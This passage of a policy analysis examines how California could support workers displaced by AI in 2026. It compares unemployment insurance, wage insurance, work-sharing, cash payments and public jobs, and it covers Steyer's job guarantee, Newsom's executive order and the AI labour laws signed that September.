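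An unemployed worker receives half of their usual pay, up to $450 a week, for up to 26 weeks. Eligibility and payments depend on wages in a 12-month base period, normally the first four of the last five completed quarters, according to the California Employment Development Department's *Unemployment Insurance Program*. To qualify, a worker must have earned at least $1,300 in the best of those quarters, or at least $900 if their total for the base period was at least 1.25 times that quarter's pay. The best quarter also sets the weekly payment, and the total payout can't exceed half of the base period's wages. Someone who earned $10,000 in one quarter and nothing in the other three would get about $385 a week, and the payments would end after 13 weeks.

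Legislators set the $450 maximum in 2001 and have not raised it since. If it had kept up with inflation, it would have reached $765 by 2024, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office. Anyone who earns more than $46,800 a year gets less than half of their pay in benefits. About half of workers earn more than that today, up from about 30% when the current benefits took effect.

Unemployment insurance leaves out most freelancers because, as Equitable Growth points out, payroll taxes from traditional employers fund the benefits, and nobody pays those taxes for an independent contractor. It also leaves out new graduates with no earnings, undocumented workers, and people who quit. Only about 40% of unemployed Californians receive benefits. Some who qualify never apply, often because they believe they aren't eligible. Employers have a reason to encourage that belief, since each successful claim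 can raise their tax rate. Researchers in Washington state found that fewer people applied when their former employer regularly appealed claims.

In a severe recession, the permanent federal-state programme extends payments by up to 13 weeks. The extension applies when the share of insured workers drawing benefits reaches 6%, or when it reaches 5% and is at least 20% higher than in the same period of the two previous years. California's share is now around 2%, judging by what the fund pays out. AI could eliminate much of the work in several occupations without bringing the statewide share close to 5%.

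California also offers up to 26 extra weeks of benefits to some people in approved training. With that extension, the Fresno claims processor could receive $450 a week for the first year after her layoff. She would then have to support herself for eight months until her first wage as a nurse.

### The debt

California borrowed heavily for its unemployment insurance fund in 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy. Of the 22 states that borrowed then, it is the only one that hasn't repaid its loan. California owed $21.7 billion at the end of 2025. The Employment Development Department expects the debt to reach $22 billion by the end of 2026 and fall to $21.4 billion a year later, according to CalTax's *UI Fund Debt Projected to Reach $22 Billion* (2026).

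The pandemic explains the size of the debt, but the fund also loses money in ordinary years. The department expects it to collect $4.9 billion in payroll taxes in 2026 and pay out $7.1 billion. The shortfall will continue indefinitely, according to CalMatters' *California’s unemployment insurance morass will become the next governor’s problem* (2026). Employers are supposed to move to a higher tax schedule when the fund runs low, but they have been on the highest one since 2004.

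The federal government recovers the loan from employers. They normally pay a federal unemployment tax of 0.6% on the same $7,000, or $42 per worker. While California is in debt, the rate rises by another 0.3 percentage points each year, or $21 per worker. The surcharge should bring in $1.6 billion in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027. CalTax, a business-backed taxpayers' association, says employers "have paid" an extra $5.97 billion, but that total includes the forecasts for 2026 and 2027.

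State taxpayers cover the interest because federal law forbids paying it from the fund. The California Department of Finance estimated the 2026–27 payment at $668 million, almost five times what the token tax would raise at the lowest rate estimated earlier. The U.S. Department of Labor projects that states' unemployment insurance loans, nearly all of them California's, will still total $9.6 billion in 2031.

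Any increase in benefits would therefore add to the borrowing unless the Legislature found new money first. The Legislative Analyst's Office called even minimal increases "unworkable" under the present system. Newsom cited the fund's finances when he vetoed a bill to cover striking workers. In 2024 state senator María Elena Durazo proposed a bill to raise benefits and the taxable wage limit, though its first draft didn't specify the new limit. She cancelled the bill's only scheduled hearing (CalMatters' *SB 1434* (2024)). The California Chamber of Commerce had listed the bill as a "job killer". It would also have charged employers another 0.5% for a separate fund for excluded workers, according to CalChamber's *Job Killer Bill Increasing Unemployment Insurance Taxes Stopped* (2024).

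The Legislative Analyst's Office has proposed an expensive plan to repair the unemployment insurance fund. It would tax the first $46,800 of each worker's wages at an average of 1.9% until the fund had built up a reserve. Employers would pay around $1,000 a year for each worker who earns more than $46,800, and they would split the old loan with the state.

The plan's method of setting employers' rates would suit an economy adopting AI particularly well. The office would base each employer's rate on whether its workforce had grown or shrunk over three years, instead of on its former employees' claims. A company that replaced staff with AI would pay a higher rate even if it only left posts empty, whereas a charge on layoffs wouldn't apply to those lost jobs. Its total bill might still fall because it would have fewer workers.

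### Raising the maximum for a $100,000 worker

Someone who earns $100,000 a year makes $1,923 a week. Unemployment insurance of $450 a week replaces 23% of that. Over 26 weeks, she would lose $50,000 in pay and receive $11,700 in benefits. She would owe federal income tax on the benefits, but no state tax.

The table estimates the cost of a higher maximum. The fund is projected to pay $7.1 billion in 2026, or about 18.7 million weekly payments at the 2024 average of $380. That average is so close to the $450 maximum that probably at least half of payments go to people at the maximum, and the table assumes exactly half. It also assumes that everyone at the maximum would get the full increase, which overstates the cost, especially in the lower rows.

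| Weekly maximum | Share of her pay replaced | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| $450 (now) | 23% | – |
| $550 | 29% | About $0.9 billion |
| $765 | 40% | Up to $2.9 billion |
| $962 | 50% | Up to $4.8 billion |

A $100 increase in the maximum weekly benefit would thus cost about $50 a year for each of California's roughly 18 million employees. The token tax could have paid for some of it, since the state can put other money into the fund. In 2022, the state used $250 million from its General Fund to pay down the loan, according to the California Employment Development Department. But $140 million a year would raise the maximum weekly benefit by only about $15.

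Steyer could have used the money more effectively by paying a larger supplement to fewer people, starting after several months out of work, when their savings were running out. He could also have spent it on payments for people the system excludes. The freelance translator would gain far more from a modest weekly payment than the engineer would from an extra $15.

### Topping up a lower wage

Many displaced workers find another job that pays less. Wage insurance temporarily covers part of the difference between their old and new pay, so it helps most after unemployment benefits have stopped.

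Congress introduced a small version in 2002 as part of its aid for workers who lost jobs to imports. In its later form, it paid people aged 50 or over half of the gap between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years, if the new job paid no more than $50,000. The claims processor, who is 52, would receive $8,500 in the first year and $1,500 in the second if she went from $62,000 to $45,000 as a nursing assistant. The $100,000 worker would get nothing if she took a job at $70,000, so a scheme for office workers would need a higher wage limit.

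Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive tested the programme by comparing workers just over 50, the qualifying age, with workers just under it. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, mostly because they spent less time unemployed. The researchers concluded that the programme paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments. The study was not a randomised trial, but workers so close in age are otherwise very similar, which makes the comparison fairly convincing.

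A randomised trial in Canada in the 1990s was less encouraging. It offered displaced workers 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found a full-time job within about six months, but this only slightly increased full-time employment. It may also matter that the American programme covered older workers, who are more likely to hold out for a salary they can no longer get.

Wage insurance pays nothing until a worker finds a new job, which is an obvious weakness in a labour market transformed by AI. It could also encourage workers to accept the first poor job available, or employers to offer lower wages. But a slow return to work is also costly, and the American evidence suggests that workers gained more from returning quickly than they would have from a longer search.

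The economist Robert Litan and Lori Kletzer proposed wage insurance in 2001. Their plan would have covered half of a displaced worker's wage loss, up to $10,000 a year, for up to two years after the layoff, at a cost in the low billions of dollars a year nationwide. Litan returned to the problem of displaced workers in autumn 2026 with *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, which sets out the details and costs of a plan to protect people from labour market disruption caused by AI.

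A state could try wage insurance without waiting for Congress. Gina Raimondo, a former governor of Rhode Island and US commerce secretary, expects governors to want outside funding first. In Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI*, she argued that philanthropy should fund pilots of wage top-ups because elected officials have little incentive to take risks. Steyer was unusually well placed to start such a pilot, since he had $2.4 billion of his own and his tax would take years to arrive.

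### Cutting hours instead of jobs

California has had a work-sharing programme since 1978, the first in the country. An employer that needs less labour cuts everyone's hours by 10% to 60%, and the unemployment fund pays each worker that percentage of their weekly benefit.

Suppose AI takes over a fifth of the work of five analysts who each earn $100,000 a year. Their employer could lay off one of them, who would receive $450 a week in unemployment benefits, or put all five on a four-day week. With the four-day week, each would get $1,538 a week from the employer and $90 from the unemployment fund, or 85% of their old pay. The fund pays $450 a week either way, but with the shorter week nobody loses a job, a work history or health insurance.

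The employer has less reason to like this arrangement, because it has to keep paying for five people's benefits and desks. Work-sharing is also meant for a temporary drop in business. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais studied Italy's version during the recession after the 2008 financial crisis and found that it saved many jobs, but the effect faded once the payments stopped. It also tended to keep people in unproductive firms. The analysts' work is unlikely to come back, so the programme would mostly give them time to look for another job while still employed. That is quite valuable, because employers generally prefer applicants who have a job.

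### Jobs or cash

All these schemes are designed for workers who will return to ordinary jobs. If AI left too few of those jobs, California would have to choose between creating work and paying people who had none. Steyer preferred creating work. He wrote in March that work gives "meaning and purpose to our lives".

Reshmaan Hussam, Erin Kelley, Gregory Lane and Fatima Zahra tested that idea in an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. They gave some refugees paid work and others the same amount in cash. The workers' psychological wellbeing improved substantially more, and 66% were willing to keep working for a while without pay. The refugees had hardly any other way to fill their days, so the effect would probably be smaller in California. But the finding fits the results from Austria's job guarantee, and German surveys in which unemployment reduces life satisfaction by much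 more than the lost income can explain.

In another German study, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed people became happier when they officially retired, although their days can't have changed much. Part of the harm of unemployment seems to come from failing to do what others expect of someone that age. If AI made it normal for a 50-year-old not to work, that part of the harm might shrink, and cash would be a closer substitute for a job.

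Supporters of cash also argue that people know what they need better than a state employment office does. The claims processor might use the money to finish a nursing course, move nearer her daughter or look after a parent. A payment can start within weeks, needs no supervisors, and doesn't oblige officials to think up projects. Critics answer that people will stop working, and two American trials have tested this:

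- OpenResearch, a group that Sam Altman helped to fund, gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group got $50. The recipients worked an hour or two less a week. Their stress and mental health improved in the first year, but the improvement didn't last.
- Stockton, a Californian city, gave 125 residents $500 a month for two years from 2019. The share with full-time jobs rose from 28% to 40% in the first year, compared with a rise from 32% to 37% among similar residents who received nothing. The pandemic then made the second year hard to interpret.

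The OpenResearch trial was much larger, so its finding of a small reduction in work is the better guide. Alaska has paid a smaller dividend for longer. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that it had not reduced overall employment, though more people worked part time. None of this research concerns people who have just lost a middle-class salary, and $1,000 a month would not cover many of their mortgages.

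The Alaskan result suggests that Steyer could have offered a dividend without undermining his jobs programme. A few hundred dollars a year doesn't replace a wage, so nobody would have to choose between the dividend and a job. He could have reconciled the dividend with his rejection of a basic income by saying that he objected only to cash as a substitute for jobs.

A basic income large enough to be a substitute was in any case beyond the state's means. Paying every Californian $1,000 a month would cost about $480 billion a year, more than the whole state budget. The realistic choice was how to help a limited number of people. For the claims processor, the options compare as follows:

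| Support | What she would receive | Public cost in the first year | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | $450 a week for 26 weeks | $11,700 | Her looking for work |
| Wage insurance on the old federal terms | Half of her lost pay, up to $10,000 in total | $8,500 | Someone hiring her for less |
| Work-sharing, one day a week | $90 a week on top of four days' pay | $4,680 | Her insurer keeping her on |
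| Cash | $1,000 a month | $12,000 | Nothing |
| Guaranteed job at $25 an hour | $52,000 and benefits | About $80,000 | The state finding useful work |

With $140 million a year, California could give about 11,700 people $1,000 a month, top up the wages of 16,000 displaced workers who took lower-paid jobs, or employ 1,750 people in public jobs. A public job is worth far more to the person who gets it than either payment, and the public gets some work in return. But if the state started with public jobs on that budget, it would have to turn most applicants away. It would do better to fund wage insurance and longer unemployment benefits first, and reserve public jobs for people who had searched for months without finding work.

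## The election and what California did next

Steyer had 25 days to campaign on the guarantee. The Democratic front-runner, Congressman Eric Swalwell, had already suspended his campaign on 12 April after the San Francisco Chronicle and CNN reported allegations of sexual misconduct, according to Ballotpedia's *Xavier Becerra (D) and Steve Hilton (R) advance from the top-two primary*. Much of the party establishment then backed Xavier Becerra, a former state attorney general and federal health secretary who had been polling in single digits.

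Becerra published his own AI plan on 4 May, four days before Steyer published his. Becerra offered support for workers but did not say how he would fund it, and Steyer attacked the plan. Steyer said a tax would fund his own plan but gave no rate, so voters could not work out the cost of either promise.

### Objections to the plan and to the man

Some of the criticism of Steyer was about his plan and would have applied to any candidate who proposed the same tax. The Chamber of Commerce said his promises would cost billions and drive out investment, and most economists who study AI taxes preferred to exempt business use.

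Much of the rest was about Steyer himself. He was a billionaire campaigning against billionaires, and critics had long attacked his hedge fund's past investments in coal and private prisons. Becerra's best-known line against him came in the week of the primary, when he said of critics like Steyer, "You can have all these great inflated promises. But delivery is more important," as CalMatters reported. The criticism fits the job guarantee, which had no wage or start date, but Becerra was talking about Steyer's promises in general.

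Steyer's supporters had equally mixed motives. Allies of Bernie Sanders backed Steyer as the progressive in the race, while Becerra had endorsements and money from both unions and industry groups. A union that wanted stronger rules on AI at work could reasonably have supported either candidate, because Steyer promised more and Becerra looked more likely to win.

The Republican, Steve Hilton, was a former Fox News host and adviser to the British prime minister David Cameron, and had Donald Trump's endorsement. He campaigned against California's high costs and heavy regulation, so a new tax on business and a state agency to regulate employers would have fitted badly with his campaign.

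AI was a small part of how the candidates presented themselves to most voters. Ballotpedia listed three priorities for each of the eight best-known candidates, and AI was not on any of the lists. Steyer's priorities were affordability, education and housing.

### The money

Steyer spent hundreds of millions of dollars of his own money on the primary, according to CalMatters. That is more than his token tax would have raised in a year at the lowest rate estimated earlier. If he spent $200 million and received about two million votes, he spent about $100 per vote.

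Meta, PG&E, Chevron and the California Chamber of Commerce were among those that funded efforts to defeat Steyer. In the final weeks, corporations and other interest groups also sharply increased their donations supporting Becerra, and Steyer made this a theme of his campaign.

This spending can't all be attributed to the job guarantee. Steyer had attacked PG&E over its prices and had campaigned against fossil fuels for more than a decade, so PG&E and Chevron had reason to oppose him whatever he proposed on AI. Of the four, only Meta runs large AI models of its own, and it would have paid the tax under any version Steyer described.

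### Third place

The Associated Press declared on Friday 5 June that Becerra would advance to the November election. With about two-thirds of the votes counted, he had nearly 27%, Hilton just over 26% and Steyer 21%. More than three million ballots remained uncounted, and they leaned Democratic because many Democrats had waited until the last minute to vote.

Steyer still had a chance of finishing second. About six million votes had been counted, and Hilton led him by roughly 300,000. To overtake Hilton, Steyer had to beat him by about ten points among the remaining ballots. He did not, and Hilton took second place.

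These totals can't show whether the guarantee gained or lost Steyer votes. Becerra's rise followed Swalwell's withdrawal, which came almost four weeks before Steyer published the guarantee, and Steyer was advertising heavily on other subjects throughout. To isolate the AI plan's effect, a pollster would have had to ask voters about it directly, ideally the same people before and after 8 May. Without that evidence, it is a guess to say that Californians rejected a job guarantee or that the idea carried Steyer to 21%.

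There is better evidence that voters cared about the problem. Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026) reports that an August survey by the Pew Research Center found fear of losing jobs was the main reason Americans gave for being concerned about AI. But someone can worry about AI and still dislike a tax on it, or not trust a state government to find them work.

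With Hilton as his opponent, Becerra had little need to discuss the guarantee, because Democrats outnumber Republicans in California by nearly two to one and forecasters already rated the November race as safe for him. If Steyer had overtaken Hilton, Steyer and Becerra would have argued over the guarantee for another five months, and Steyer would have come under pressure to name a wage and a tax rate.

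### Newsom's order of 21 May

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-6-26, on AI and jobs, on 21 May, 13 days after Steyer's launch and 12 days before the primary. Piedmont Exedra's *After AI layoffs, Newsom orders state government to find ways to ease* (2026) put the order in the context of layoffs at technology companies, public anxiety about AI and Newsom's expected run for president.

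In *Executive Order N-6-26*, Governor Newsom gave the agencies under his control 14 instructions, mostly to study things and report back. The table lists the most important ones for displaced workers among those with deadlines.

| Subject | What Newsom asked for | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A review of the evidence on AI and California's labour market, including early warning signs | 19 August |
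| Unemployment claims | A public dashboard of AI's effects on employment | 19 August |
| Union contracts | A review of how collective bargaining deals with AI | 15 October |
| Training | A review of whether state programmes prepare people for growing occupations | 15 October |
| AI companies' revenue | Options for directing part of it to uses of AI that benefit the public | 15 October |
| Layoff notices | Recommendations for updating the Cal/WARN law | 17 November |
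| Severance and subsidised jobs | A review of what the state and other countries do, with any recommendations | 17 November |
| Work-sharing | A plan to get more people enrolled | 17 November |
| Community service | More places for people who have been out of work for a long time | 17 November |

### Severance

Severance is money an employer pays to someone it lays off. Neither federal nor California law generally requires private employers to pay it, so an office worker's severance depends on her contract, her union or her employer's goodwill. Newsom asked the state's Labor and Workforce Development Agency to consider severance along with other compensation, such as shares in the company.

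Since 2023, New Jersey has required larger employers that lay off 50 or more people to pay severance of at least one week's wages for each year of service. If California adopted the same rule, the claims processor from Fresno, who earns $62,000 a year, would receive about $23,800 if she had worked for her insurer for 20 years. That is twice what unemployment insurance would pay her over 26 weeks.

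A severance rule has advantages over Steyer's guarantee. The employer pays, so the state doesn't have to wait for a new tax, and nobody needs to establish whether AI caused the layoff. It would also make replacing staff a little more expensive. But graduates who can't find a first job and freelance translators would get nothing from it. Employers could also avoid the payments by laying people off in rounds small enough to escape Cal/WARN.

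### Subsidised jobs and service

Subsidised employment comes closest to a job guarantee of anything in the order. The state pays some or all of a new employee's wages for a limited time, and an ordinary employer supplies the work. Newsom named two existing models for the agency to review: CalWORKs, a California programme that gives cash aid to families with children and also arranges work, and JobsNOW, a San Francisco programme that subsidises wages.

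Subsidizing wages would help many more people than creating public jobs with the same money. If the state paid half the wages of someone earning $25 an hour for six months, it would spend $13,000. The $140 million that the token tax would raise at the lowest rate would cover about 10,800 people this way, compared with 1,750 in public jobs for a year. But some employers would take the subsidy for people they were going to hire anyway, and others would let the worker go when it ran out.

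Employers also still choose whom to hire. This is the main reason a subsidy falls short of a guarantee, because the people no employer will hire even at half the cost are those who most need a state guarantee. Austria's scheme addressed this by combining subsidised jobs with a social enterprise that employed everyone else.

Newsom's instruction on community service is a small step towards a job guarantee. He told agencies to promote service places for the long-term unemployed and to look at expanding the California Service Corps, whose members do work such as tutoring and conservation. A larger corps could employ some people whom companies turn away. But service programmes often pay only a modest allowance, which someone with a mortgage would struggle to live on.

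### Training and work-sharing

Newsom's training instructions resemble what Steyer described to the KQED audience five days later. Newsom asked agencies to connect unemployed people with courses, including through Workforce Pell Grants, a new form of federal aid for short job-training programmes. He also told the Employment Development Department to write a guide for local job centres on helping people who had lost work in occupations exposed to AI. His instructions lacked the best feature of Steyer's version, which asked employers to commit in advance to hiring the people who finished a course.

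In the preamble, Newsom wrote that efforts under his existing Jobs First initiative, which supports regional economic plans, helped create more than 61,000 jobs and train more than 142,000 workers in 2025. At that pace, California would need over three years to reach 200,000 jobs, the low end of what Steyer's "hundreds of thousands" could mean. Some of the 61,000 jobs might have existed without the state's help.

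Newsom also described work-sharing as "underutilized". Enrolling more employers would cost little to attempt, although the payments would come from the indebted unemployment fund.

### Studying options and promising jobs

Newsom's order ends by stating that it does not "create any rights or benefits" enforceable against the state. This wording is standard, but it distinguishes the order from a guarantee. If an agency recommended subsidised jobs and the state funded too few, a person left without one would have no claim and no one to appeal to.

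Despite its title, Steyer's plan didn't give displaced workers a claim to a job either, so a Californian laid off in the summer of 2026 would have been no better able to demand work under it than under Newsom's order. The agencies could at least start carrying out the order the next day with their existing staff.

Newsom's order overlapped with the token tax in one respect. He asked for options that could include "voluntary or mandatory programs" directing a portion of AI companies' revenue to beneficial uses of AI. The law firm Reed Smith wrote in *What's new in California's response to AI workforce disruption* that a mandatory programme would raise the possibility of a state levy on AI firms.

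Such a levy would resemble Dario Amodei's tax on revenue more than Steyer's charge per token. Newsom wanted the money to pay for uses of AI that the market neglects, such as work on climate change or food security, and did not suggest using it for displaced workers' wages. A governor could not impose the levy by executive order.

### The reports

The Governor of California (2026) announced the dashboard on 25 June, almost eight weeks early. It's unclear whether the agencies finished the other reviews on time, or what they recommended. Newsom asked the agencies to send him most of the reviews but didn't tell them to publish them. He also told the Employment Development Department to ask businesses how technology affects their hiring and to publish a summary twice a year until the end of 2027. If businesses answer candidly, their answers could help fill the gap in the unemployment claims data,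 which mostly miss people who were never hired.

Newsom signed SB 951, which added an AI disclosure to the Cal/WARN law on layoff notices, on 30 September. The agency's recommendations on that law, part of the governor's own review, were not due until 17 November. If the agency recommended something stronger, such as a lower threshold or a longer notice period, Becerra and the Legislature would have to amend the law again.

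In May the state also opened a round of public deliberation on AI and work through Engaged California, its online platform. Displaced workers could use it to tell officials what would help them. Newsom had told agencies to follow the findings, but only "to the extent practicable".

### The union bills

In February, union leaders had told Newsom that his decisions on AI would affect their support if he ran for president. They pressed him to sign nine bills. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he signed seven and vetoed two that would have protected healthcare workers. CalMatters first published the story with "only some" in the headline, before several decisions were known, and changed it after they were announced.

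Some of the September laws came from the nine and others had separate union support. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) listed these among the AI measures that Newsom signed that month:

| Law | Main effect |
|---|---|
| SB 947 | Employers can't discipline or fire someone on the word of an automated system alone |
| SB 951 | Notices of mass layoffs must disclose the role of AI |
| AB 1883 | Employers can't use AI surveillance to infer workers' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems |
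| AB 1331 | Employers can't use surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms |
| AB 1979 | Licensed professionals, not AI, make the decisions in patient care |
| SB 928 | California State University can't replace faculty with AI |
| AB 2148 | Public school employees and contractors must be people |
| AB 1609 | Businesses must provide a human customer service agent within 15 minutes of a request |

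Most of these laws govern how employers treat the staff they keep. SB 947 requires an employer that relies primarily on software when dismissing someone to have a person check the decision against other relevant information (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). This should help a warehouse worker flagged for dismissal because of a faulty productivity score, but not a support agent whose manager reviews the figures, agrees that a chatbot is cheaper and closes her team.

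Newsom had vetoed an earlier version of SB 947 in 2025. Legislators weakened the new version before it reached him by removing workers' right to appeal, their right to sue to make an employer comply, and coverage of contractors. Lorena Gonzalez, the federation's president, said it should have been stronger. The Chamber of Commerce opposed both SB 947 and SB 951 because of compliance costs and possible penalties.

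AB 1883's ban on reading emotions may cover software that is already in use. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the healthcare company Kaiser Permanente, told Johnson that her hoarse voice has caused her trouble with software that scores her empathy. A company could argue, though, that such software scores how a call sounded rather than what the employee felt.

Three of the laws protect jobs directly. Steyer had predicted that AI could not take over teaching, and SB 928 and AB 2148 write that into law by requiring people in classrooms. They don't require school districts to keep as many teachers as they have now, so a district could still use AI to justify larger classes.

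AB 1609 may preserve more private jobs than the rest. If 600 customers an hour ask for a person and each conversation takes ten minutes, a company needs about 100 agents to keep up. With fewer, the queue keeps growing and waits soon pass 15 minutes. The number of protected jobs depends on how many customers still ask for a person, and it will shrink if they come to prefer the chatbot. As long as they don't, the company has to pay for the agents, without a tax or a state payroll.

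The two vetoed bills were probably the two still awaiting a decision when CalMatters first published its story. One would have barred replacing mental health workers with AI, as Illinois has done. The other would have protected healthcare workers from retaliation if they refused to follow an AI recommendation. Without it, the law still supports a nurse who overrules the software in a treatment decision, but she has less protection if her manager retaliates.

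Annette Bernhardt, who studies technology and work at the University of California, Berkeley, told Merchant that the laws were "a breakthrough moment in tech policy" but that much more remained to be done (*California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, 2026). The laws cover much of what Steyer wanted from his AI Worker Protection Administration, including human oversight, but they leave enforcement to existing bodies and provide no money for people who lose their jobs.

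### Becerra takes over

Becerra won in November and takes office in January 2027. He and Hilton had only one scheduled debate, on 30 September, hours after Newsom signed the workplace laws. After the primary, CalMatters noted that Becerra had proposed no major departure from Newsom's policies. His more specific promises were about the cost of living, such as declaring a state of emergency to freeze utility and home insurance rates.

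Becerra's clearest commitment on AI since the election is about safety. On 18 November Newsom released recommendations from a panel he had set up in September. They include independent oversight of AI companies, enforceable safety standards and a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). He said AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety". He doesn't mention jobs in the quoted remarks.

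Safety legislation suits a governor with no money to spend, because the state can make AI companies pay most of the cost of inspections. Support for displaced workers is harder, because Becerra inherits a forecast deficit and the unemployment fund's debt, and his May plan didn't identify any revenue for the help it offered. He has to propose a budget by 10 January, within a week of taking office, and it will be the first test of whether he intends to fund that support.

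He could act on some of Newsom's ideas without spending much money. A severance law would put the cost on employers, and the state could use its existing staff to promote work-sharing. He could also publish the reviews Newsom commissioned, so that legislators could see what the agencies think would work before writing new bills.

The token tax and the job guarantee are now proposed separately. Casar's bill in Congress includes the tax and would add public jobs if unemployment rises far enough. Pressley's resolution calls for a job guarantee without a tax on AI. Becerra's pledge for January includes neither.

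Californians could still vote on Steyer's version, because an initiative doesn't need the governor's support. Steyer and several unions have the money to gather the signatures. A campaign on the same schedule as Proposition 41's would have to settle its final wording by about January 2028 to get on the November 2028 ballot. It would also have to set an exact tax rate, because Steyer proposed only "a fraction of a cent".
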